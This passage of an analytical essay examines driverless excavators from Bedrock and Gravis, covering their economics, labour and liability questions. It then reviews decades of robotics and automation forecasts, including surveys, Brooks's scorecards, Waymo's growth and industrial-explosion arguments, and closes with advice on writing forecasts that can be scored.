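3. The system checks whether the machine is making progress and alerts a remote person if it gets stuck.

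Bedrock says its autonomous excavator stops if a person gets too close and restarts by itself once the area is clear, according to The Rundown's *Bedrock's autonomous excavators target construction's operator shortage*.

Several of the most experienced operators at Sundt Construction, an American contractor, helped train the system. Dan Green, who managed the project for Sundt, told ENR that this combined the knowledge of many operators into one.

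Gravis spun out of ETH Zurich in 2022 and trains its models largely in simulation. It sells two levels of automation: Gravis Rack controls the machine, while Gravis Copilot assists an operator who stays in the cab. Gravis claims productivity gains of up to 30% over manual operation (Stanciuc, in *Gravis Robotics has raised a $200M Series A led by SoftBank*, 2026). That figure is a best case and may come from operators using Copilot, so it is weak evidence of how fast an excavator digs with an empty cab.

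### Empty cabs since August 2026

Bedrock first tested its machines under human supervision. In 2025 its excavators loaded trucks for Sundt on a 130-acre factory site in the American Southwest and moved 65,000 of about 700,000 cubic yards. Green estimated that they accounted for about 10% of excavator use there. The 12-ton machine in Zurich would have taken about 520 hours to move 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) if it had kept up its pace. Bedrock's machines weighed 20 to 80 tons, so they probably needed fewer hours. C4 Ventures, a Bedrock investor, later counted more than 40 machines in testing across five states.

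Paid digging with nobody in the cab started in mid-August 2026. The first sites were a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, an earthmoving project of several million cubic yards in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a 1.2-million-cubic-yard project with Zachry Construction. The machines cleared ground and made rough cuts, and people did the more precise work. Bedrock markets a kit for contractors' own fleets, but these were new excavators that it had fitted out and tested itself.

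The volumes describe the whole projects. The Rundown notes that Bedrock has not established how much of the earth its machines moved. The other important figures are missing too:

| Measure | What Bedrock has published about empty-cab work |
| --- | --- |
| Volume moved | No figure |
| Operating hours | No figure |
| Speed against an operator | Approaching human productivity, with no figure |
| Remote help | Rare, with no figure |
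| Machines per remote supervisor | No figure |
| Incidents and near misses | No figure |

By October Bedrock said it had more than doubled its customer base since 2025, with new contractors in Minnesota, Missouri, Georgia and elsewhere (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*). That puts the company somewhere between paid pilots and repeat sales. Contractors ordering more machines after a full season would be a better sign than new customers.

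Bedrock raised $600 million that month, and SoftBank put $200 million into Gravis in August. These deals show that investors believe in driverless digging, but they are not evidence that it is profitable. SoftBank also backed Katerra, a construction company that filed for bankruptcy in 2021.

### Why digging suits a robot

Excavation avoids most of the costs that made earlier construction robots uneconomical. The excavator is already on the site, can already reach and lift, and needs no special blocks, guide wires or wider passages. Large projects also give it many hours of work. Eric Cylwik, Sundt's director of innovation, described the truck loading as a very similar task for 12 hours a day, seven days a week. If the project lasts a year, that is over 4,000 hours, whereas Shimizu's ceiling robot had 128 hours of work in a typical office building.

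Loose tolerances help even more. An empty scoop, unlike a missed brick, needs no repair, because the next scoop takes what it left. If 1% of an excavator's scoops come up empty, it moves 1% less earth, and nobody has to intervene unless the machine gets stuck. Rough cuts can be several centimetres out because a person or a finer machine will finish the surface.

Large earthmoving sites also have few people on foot, and a contractor can use satellite positioning to keep the excavator within a set area without building a fence. Mines did something similar with driverless haul trucks, although construction sites have more visitors. Bedrock says its machines work beside other equipment without physical barriers.

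Operators are scarce and expensive, particularly on remote sites, but their wages are a small part of what the work costs. In an invented example, an excavator costs $100 an hour to own and run, its operator costs $40, and the four trucks it fills cost $100 each with their drivers. Replacing the operator with a quarter of a remote supervisor's time cuts the total from $540 an hour to $510, before the cost of the automation kit. The excavator then has to dig at 94% of the operator's speed to break even, because the trucks wait whenever it is slow. If the contractor could send fewer trucks so that none of them waited, 79% would be enough. A robot "approaching human productivity" might therefore make or lose money. If no operator is available, though, the alternative is an idle excavator, so even a slow robot is worth having.

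### How much of this is due to learning

The progress seems to come mostly from the nature of the job rather than from advances in robot learning. Engineered software could load trucks from a pile in 1998, and Built's kit was digging trenches commercially before anyone had trained a large robot model. ExT performed about as well as specialised controllers, and it learned two of its four skills by copying a conventional planner. *From Target Selection to Digging* goes further by separating conventional control from learned control. Its scaled-down excavator follows set waypoints through the air, and a learned model takes over only for the digging, where the soil's resistance is hard to predict.

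Learning makes it easier to move a system from one soil, machine or site to the next. Bedrock has fitted its system to excavators of very different sizes, which would have required a lot of retuning with older methods. Cameras and learned vision also make it more practical to work near trucks and people than satellite coordinates alone would. These gains cut the integration cost that stopped so many earlier robots, but so far they have been applied to the easiest part of an operator's work.

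Trenches will be a better test, because the machine has to hold a precise line and depth. Haydon, an Arizona contractor that uses Bedrock's system for earthwork in Texas, plans to try digging them with it (Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026)). Digging beside a live gas pipe would be even harder. ExT's fourth skill detects an obstacle when the arm stalls against it, which is acceptable for a rock, but by then the arm could have damaged a pipe.

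### Operators, contractors and liability

Equipment operators have more reason to worry than the masons who welcomed the MULE lifting aid, because a driverless machine eliminates the operator's whole job. Operators who train the system might also ask what they get for helping to automate their own work. Their union in the United States, the International Union of Operating Engineers, got involved early, agreeing with Built in 2020 to develop training for people who run robotic equipment. The training protects members only if they get the new jobs, and each site will have fewer jobs if one person supervises several machines.

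Cylwik answers that robots free operators from dull work for more difficult tasks. This argument holds while operators are scarce. The Rundown cites a September 2026 survey in which 42% of contractors reported delays because of labour shortages, but 37% had also cut their own workforce by at least 5%. The survey covers all building trades, so it doesn't measure the shortage of excavator operators.

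Contractors question whether driverless excavators are reliable. Every later trade waits for the earthwork, so a machine that stops for half a day can cost far more than it saves in wages. Contractors will also want to know how the machines perform in mud, dust and bad weather, and what the kit and its support cost.

Liability is more complicated when an excavator has no driver. American safety rules require a contractor to find out where buried pipes and cables run before digging. If an operator then hits one, the contractor is usually liable for its employee's mistake. With a retrofitted machine, the fault could lie with the manager who set the plan, the contractor who ran the site, the start-up whose model missed the markings, or the excavator's maker, if a hydraulic part it supplied failed. The maker could reply that somebody else had modified its machine. Contracts and insurers will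 have to divide the risk, and published incident rates would make that much easier. If one manufacturer sold the excavator and the software together, fewer parties would be involved in a dispute. Caterpillar took a step in that direction in September 2026, when it announced a partnership with the autonomy start-up FieldAI (Thibault (2026), in *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation*).

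## Forecasts of physical automation, 1980s to 2026

It is too early to tell how far driverless excavators will spread. But people have forecast the automation of physical work for decades, and many of the dates they predicted have passed.

### Forecasts that have come due

In July 1989 the developers of Australia's sheep-shearing robot thought production might begin in 1991, but no shearing robot has reached the market. In 1994 Ueno, a construction-robot engineer in Japan, expected building investment to keep rising and the industry to be short of more than two million workers by 2010. Investment instead fell to about half of its early-1990s peak, and the industry lost nearly two million workers. Ueno's error was about the economy, but it mattered for the robots because contractors had built them partly to relieve a labor shortage.

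Moravec made a broader forecast in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 1999), expecting person-sized robots to do simple chores by 2010, including vacuuming, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. Robots were vacuuming before 2010, but they were much smaller than he expected, and robots now deliver food in limited areas of several cities. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a review for Epoch AI, found no robot that had lifted a bag out of an indoor bin and tied it shut. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model learned to replace a bin bag soon afterwards, but its published tests do not include taking the rubbish to the outdoor bin.

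The best-known forecast about jobs is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on nine features of those jobs, such as finger dexterity, work in cramped spaces and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed 47% of American employment as at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two". The estimates were 90% for roofers, 89% for taxi drivers and 82% for bricklayers.

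Employment in American construction grew by about 40% between 2013 and 2025. This doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what machines could do, not what employers would buy. But it is hard to see what would, since they gave no firm date or standard of speed or cost. Their estimate also relied on prefabrication moving building work into factories, where conditions vary less. Katerra tried this with more than $1 billion and went bankrupt.

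*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked more precise questions. It surveyed 352 researchers in mid-2016, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The table gives the dates by which their combined forecast put the chance of success at 50%.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Forecast | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Early 2022 | Good results on simple items, but much too slow |
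| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware | Late 2024 | No published robot can do this with an arbitrary set |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Common in some mines, at an early stage on public roads |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | About 2059 | AI systems now produce original proofs on long-standing open problems |

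The researchers expected robots to fold laundry almost 40 years before computers did publishable mathematics, but the mathematics came first. They were too optimistic about the physical tasks and far too pessimistic about the intellectual one, so adding a few years to every date would not correct their forecasts.

Laundry-folding robots have fallen short mainly on speed. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeed 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. They take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel and at least ten times as long for jeans. Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Dyna's shirt-folding robot folds about 40 shirts an hour. Rivière and Denain rate laundry folding as "validated in lab", but their definition allows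 a robot to be ten times slower than a person, so robots that fail the 2016 test still qualify.

A follow-up survey in late 2019, reported in Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), repeated some of these questions and added others. The median respondent gave laundry folding a 50% chance within five years and 80% within ten. The figures were 50% and 90% for IKEA furniture assembly, and 20% and 70% for a milestone labelled "autonomous vehicles drive best". Only 17 to 25 people answered each question. Respondents expected furniture assembly to be automated before driving, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, while Rivière and Denain describe furniture assembly as still at an early research stage. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot positioned the planks of a simple shelf and a person drove all the screws.

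The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in 2023. Of the 18 tasks that the paper compares with 2016, 15 had later forecasts. Respondents gave folding laundry at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033, and wiring a house was among the few tasks they thought would take longer. Outsiders cannot check what a laboratory could do if it chose to, so public robot demonstrations are only indirect evidence on these forecasts, including those from 2016.

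### Brooks's yearly scores

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions, which he has publicly reviewed every January since. He marked most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a year, and some "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In the latest January review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. That July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open.

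| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Still open, although Waymo "looks and feels like this" |
| A robot that carries a package from the van into the house | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | Correct, no plausible demonstration |
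| A robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No demonstration, later dates in danger |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Open |

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens too soon, so someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would have a nearly perfect record so far. Brooks's record shows that he was right to resist the optimism of 2018, but it is much weaker evidence that he can tell which machines will arrive in 2030 and which in 2045. His "by" dates are more informative, but few of those for robots have passed.

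The 2032 prediction is the hardest to score. Passengers in San Francisco were already using a similar service about eight years before Brooks's date. Brooks does not accept that the prediction failed, because people still help the cars remotely, and in 2018 a driverless car meant one that needed no such help. This is a fair reading of the original promise, but a Waymo car drives itself between requests for help, and a passenger or a taxi driver would say that the prediction had failed. Brooks's economic argument is stronger, since paying remote staff brings back part of the cost of an attendant. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money.

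Brooks may need to reconsider his verdict on homes in January. In September, Figure's robots did chores in 30 rented homes that were new to them, two months after he wrote that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could cope with real houses. He would probably object that rented homes are tidy, and his prediction also mentions steps and clutter.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars show how a long delay can end in rapid growth. A car drove itself on a German freeway in 1987, and in 2007 a race in a mock city, held by the American defence research agency DARPA, persuaded many people that such cars were practical. By 2017 executives were promising them within a few years. Brooks collected 20 of these predictions. By the end of 2025, 18 had come due, and on his strict reading none had come true.

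In October 2020, 33 years after the German drive, Waymo opened a taxi service near Phoenix to the public with nobody in the front seats. Its main rival, Cruise, suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise's parent, General Motors, closed the business a year later. In August 2025 Waymo had an estimated 1,800 cars in five cities.

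Then growth sped up. Waymo had promised to be in ten cities by the end of 2026, and by early September it was in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists 13 metropolitan areas at the same date. The following month Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

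This growth also makes one of Brooks's early verdicts look less certain. He argued in July that Waymo could not go from ten cities to 50 in 2027. If the number of areas grew by the same factor in 2027 as in 2026, it would reach 35 to 40. He would still be right, but by a smaller margin than he implied. His wording could also count against him, because a list of the 100 biggest cities includes suburbs such as Mesa and Chandler, which Waymo serves as part of greater Phoenix.

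The ride count does not reflect some of the service's problems. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. This is another form of the utilisation problem, although human taxi drivers also cover many miles between fares. In May 2026 Waymo pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents.

Interventions can also come all at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but some stopped to ask staff for confirmation, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. A company that sets its staffing by the average intervention rate will be short of people on the worst days. A warehouse with a hundred robots would have the same problem if a supplier changed its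 packaging overnight.

Executives' 2017 forecasts for driverless taxis were wrong for years. A forecast that the taxis would stay a curiosity, based on the missed dates and Cruise's collapse at the end of 2023, would also have been wrong within three years.

### The argument from the base rate

The case for expecting slow spread goes like this:

1. Few robots for work outside factories became lasting products. Bock and Yoshida's rough count for construction is about 10%.
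2. Most of them failed because of low reliability, high integration costs, too few working hours, and industries made up of small firms.
3. Better models leave most of these problems in place.
4. Hardware takes decades to spread even after it works.

Brooks defends the fourth step in his essay on the four time scales. He estimates that software usually takes 20 years or more to reach wide use and that hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the economy, such as household electricity and container shipping, needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people make the "this time is different" mistake in every case. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether the pace has changed.

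The third step is the weakest. Learned models already make programming and some tooling cheaper, but so far they have done much less to cut the costs of testing, safety approval, transport between sites and wear. They also cannot give a small builder enough work to keep a robot busy. The third step therefore holds for some barriers and not others, and the balance depends on the trade.

A base rate is a starting point, and evidence about a particular robot should move it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

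odds of lasting, after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the robot will last ÷ chance of seeing it if the robot will fail)

With a 10% base rate, the odds that a robot becomes a lasting product are 1 to 9. Many robots that later failed, including Shimizu's fireproofing robot, had done well in field trials. If every lasting product does well in a trial and 80% of the failures do too, a good trial multiplies the odds by 1.25 and raises the probability only to about 12%. If 90% of lasting products get repeat orders from several unrelated customers after a year of use and only 5% of the failures do, those orders multiply the odds by 18 and raise the probability to 67%. The percentages are invented, but they show why an impressive demonstration should change a forecast much less than repeat orders do.

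The 10% also applies to single products, not a whole field. If 30 companies each have a 10% chance and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). Their outcomes are partly linked, since a slump can end many of them at once, as it did in Japan. Even so, a forecaster can consistently expect most of today's robot companies to fail and some to build a lasting product. Japan's record also shows that a few successes may not change much. About 20 of its 200 robots succeeded by Bock and Yoshida's count, but the number of homes built per worker later fell.

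### The argument that learned robots are different

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways to forecast AI. One extrapolates from what past systems could do. The other estimates how hard a task is from the resources of the human brain, the available training data, and how difficult it is to tell a system whether it has succeeded. The base-rate argument from past stalls uses the first method. People who expect fast growth mostly rely on the second, and say that robots engineered for one job are the wrong comparison for robots that share a model.

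Rivière and Denain point out that every leading company working on the hardest robot tasks now starts from a pretrained model. In a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, an adapted general model matched or outperformed single-task models on nearly all tasks. But Rivière and Denain found few demonstrations of robots coping with new objects or places, and they consider this the main bottleneck.

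Arguments from task difficulty do not always predict fast automation, either. Moravec's argument from evolution implies that machines should find movement harder to learn than abstract thought. Robot data are also scarce, and feedback from real attempts is expensive. Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting abilities and no reliable principle for telling easy tasks from hard ones. The 2016 survey is consistent with his claim.

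The boldest version of the argument, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) from the research group Forethought, describes three stages that would follow once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots run factories that build more robots, with the number of robots doubling about once a year. The last and most speculative stage uses nanotechnology. The first stage needs no robots, so slow progress in dexterity would not prevent it.

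Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The idea is that an economy with robot workers can put its output back into more machines and more workers. In simplified form:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × capital needed per unit of yearly output ÷ share of output reinvested

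Output here means what is left after paying for materials and replacing worn-out equipment. If all output is reinvested, a doubling time of one year implies that the machines and buildings are worth about 1.4 years of output. If the owners reinvest half, the formula gives a doubling time of two years, and Binder's fuller calculation gives 20 months. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and extra factories would have no workers.

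The arithmetic is plausible if an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot. The reasoning is that remote work already demands spatial reasoning and real-time control. So far, AI systems have become good at some remote work without becoming equally good at running robots. In 2026 they were proving new theorems, while Figure's best household model completed 56% of its chores. Binder could correctly reply that today's systems are still far from doing every remote job, so the record neither refutes nor confirms the premise.

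Binder also argues that hardware is not the bottleneck, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This shows that the machines can do the work, but not that they do it quickly. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

The claim that robot labour will be cheap depends heavily on speed. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Rivière and Denain say most robots are three to ten times slower than people. At a quarter of a person's speed, the robot would save $7.50 an hour and take 24 weeks to pay off. Adding $20,000 for integration makes it 40 weeks, still a very good return. But if the robot also needs a quarter of the time of an attendant who earns $30 an hour, it saves nothing and never pays for itself.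 Cheap robot labour therefore depends more on whether the robot can work unattended than on its price.

Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before more workers are needed, because everyone else can move to that task. The maximum increase is 1 ÷ (1 − share automated), so it drops quickly when less of the work is automated. Kajima's AMURAD factory covered at most about 60% of the labour on its building, which would allow only a 2.5-fold increase.

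This reply to the base-rate argument is better than it first looks, because fast growth would not require millions of small firms to change their habits. Investors could build new automated factories beside the old economy, and factories are structured environments, where robots have always done best. But someone has to build the factories, and robots have their worst record in construction. A forecast of yearly doubling therefore depends partly on how well robots can do construction work. Bedrock's excavators are early evidence for the forecast, but evidence about wiring and pipework would be more informative.

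### Current forecasts for robots

Forecasts made in the past three years require very different rates of growth. In September 2025 the International Federation of Robotics expected yearly installations of industrial robots to pass 700,000 by 2028, up from 542,000 in 2024. Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid sales worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that shipments would reach 1.4 million in 2035. Brooks mentions the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American homes, or about 13 million households, by 2030.

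| Forecast | Growth it implies |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial robots (International Federation of Robotics) | About 7% a year |
| Warehouse robots (Rivière and Denain) | 15–20% a year |
| Humanoids shipped by 2035 (Goldman Sachs) | About 60% a year |
| Humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030 | Shipments nearly quadruple every year |

Goldman Sachs had raised its estimate fourfold in about a year, so the estimate was not very stable. Morgan Stanley (2025) expected more than a billion humanoids by 2050 but relatively slow adoption until the mid-2030s. The household forecast looks impossible because the number of robots would have to nearly quadruple each year for five years, with all of them going to American homes, and current models still need remote human operators for much of the work.

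Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans by 2116, and every task by 2047. The two questions are nearly the same, so the wording changed the answer by about 70 years.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a more recent panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. AI could outperform those professionals without being able to do physical tasks, so the forecasts have little bearing on robots.

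### Writing a forecast that can be scored

The forecast "Robots will do factory work by 2030" is too vague to test, because robots already do some factory work and probably won't do all of it by then. A useful forecast names the task, the kind of site, the speed, the intervention rate, the share of working hours, the deadline and the records that will be used to check it. Speed should be averaged over scheduled hours, including stops, so that a good ten-minute video isn't enough to meet the forecast.

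The example is the job that Apptronik's robot did for Mercedes-Benz, picking loose parts out of bulk bins and placing them in the order the assembly line needs. To count, a robot must do this job at a car plant anywhere in Europe or North America by 31 December 2030, using a general model rather than a program written for that job. The probabilities are illustrative judgements.

| Stage | What would count | Chance by the end of 2030 |
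| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | The robot does the job on a working line | Done in 2026, at 96% success |
| Paid pilot | A plant pays for three months of production, at 100 correct parts an hour and no more than one intervention an hour | 90% |
| Repeated sales | Three carmakers with no stake in the developer each reorder after a year of use, with no more than one intervention per eight-hour shift | 40% |
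| Large share of hours | Such robots do a tenth of all the hours spent on this job | 6% |

Each row depends on the one above it. The 40% is the 90% chance of a successful pilot multiplied by a 45% chance of repeated sales if the pilot succeeds. The 6% is that 40% multiplied by a 15% chance of the next outcome if there are repeated sales.

The third row matters most, and it depends mainly on how fast the error rate falls. At 120 parts an hour, limiting interventions to one per shift requires a success rate of about 99.9%. Improving from 96% to that rate means cutting failures by a factor of 40, or a little more than five halvings. If failures halve every six months, the robots reach 99.9% in mid-2029, which leaves just enough time for a year of use and a reorder. If failures halve once a year, they reach it in early 2032. Brooks's rule of ten years for each additional nine of reliability gives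 about 2043.

Physical Intelligence roughly halved failures on some tasks with a single round of practice. This supports the faster rates, but later halvings may be harder. Car plants also have a better base rate than building sites because they already buy robots and can run them for two or three shifts. That is why the estimate is well above 10%.

After a forecast's deadline, forecasters can grade it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score on one question is little evidence of skill, but the average over dozens of questions distinguishes informed forecasters from those who are merely pessimistic or optimistic.

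The estimated chance of repeated sales should rise well above half if Mercedes-Benz or BMW publishes an intervention rate close to one per shift in 2027. It should fall below 20% if no carmaker without a stake in a developer has placed a second order by the end of 2028, however good the demonstration videos are.
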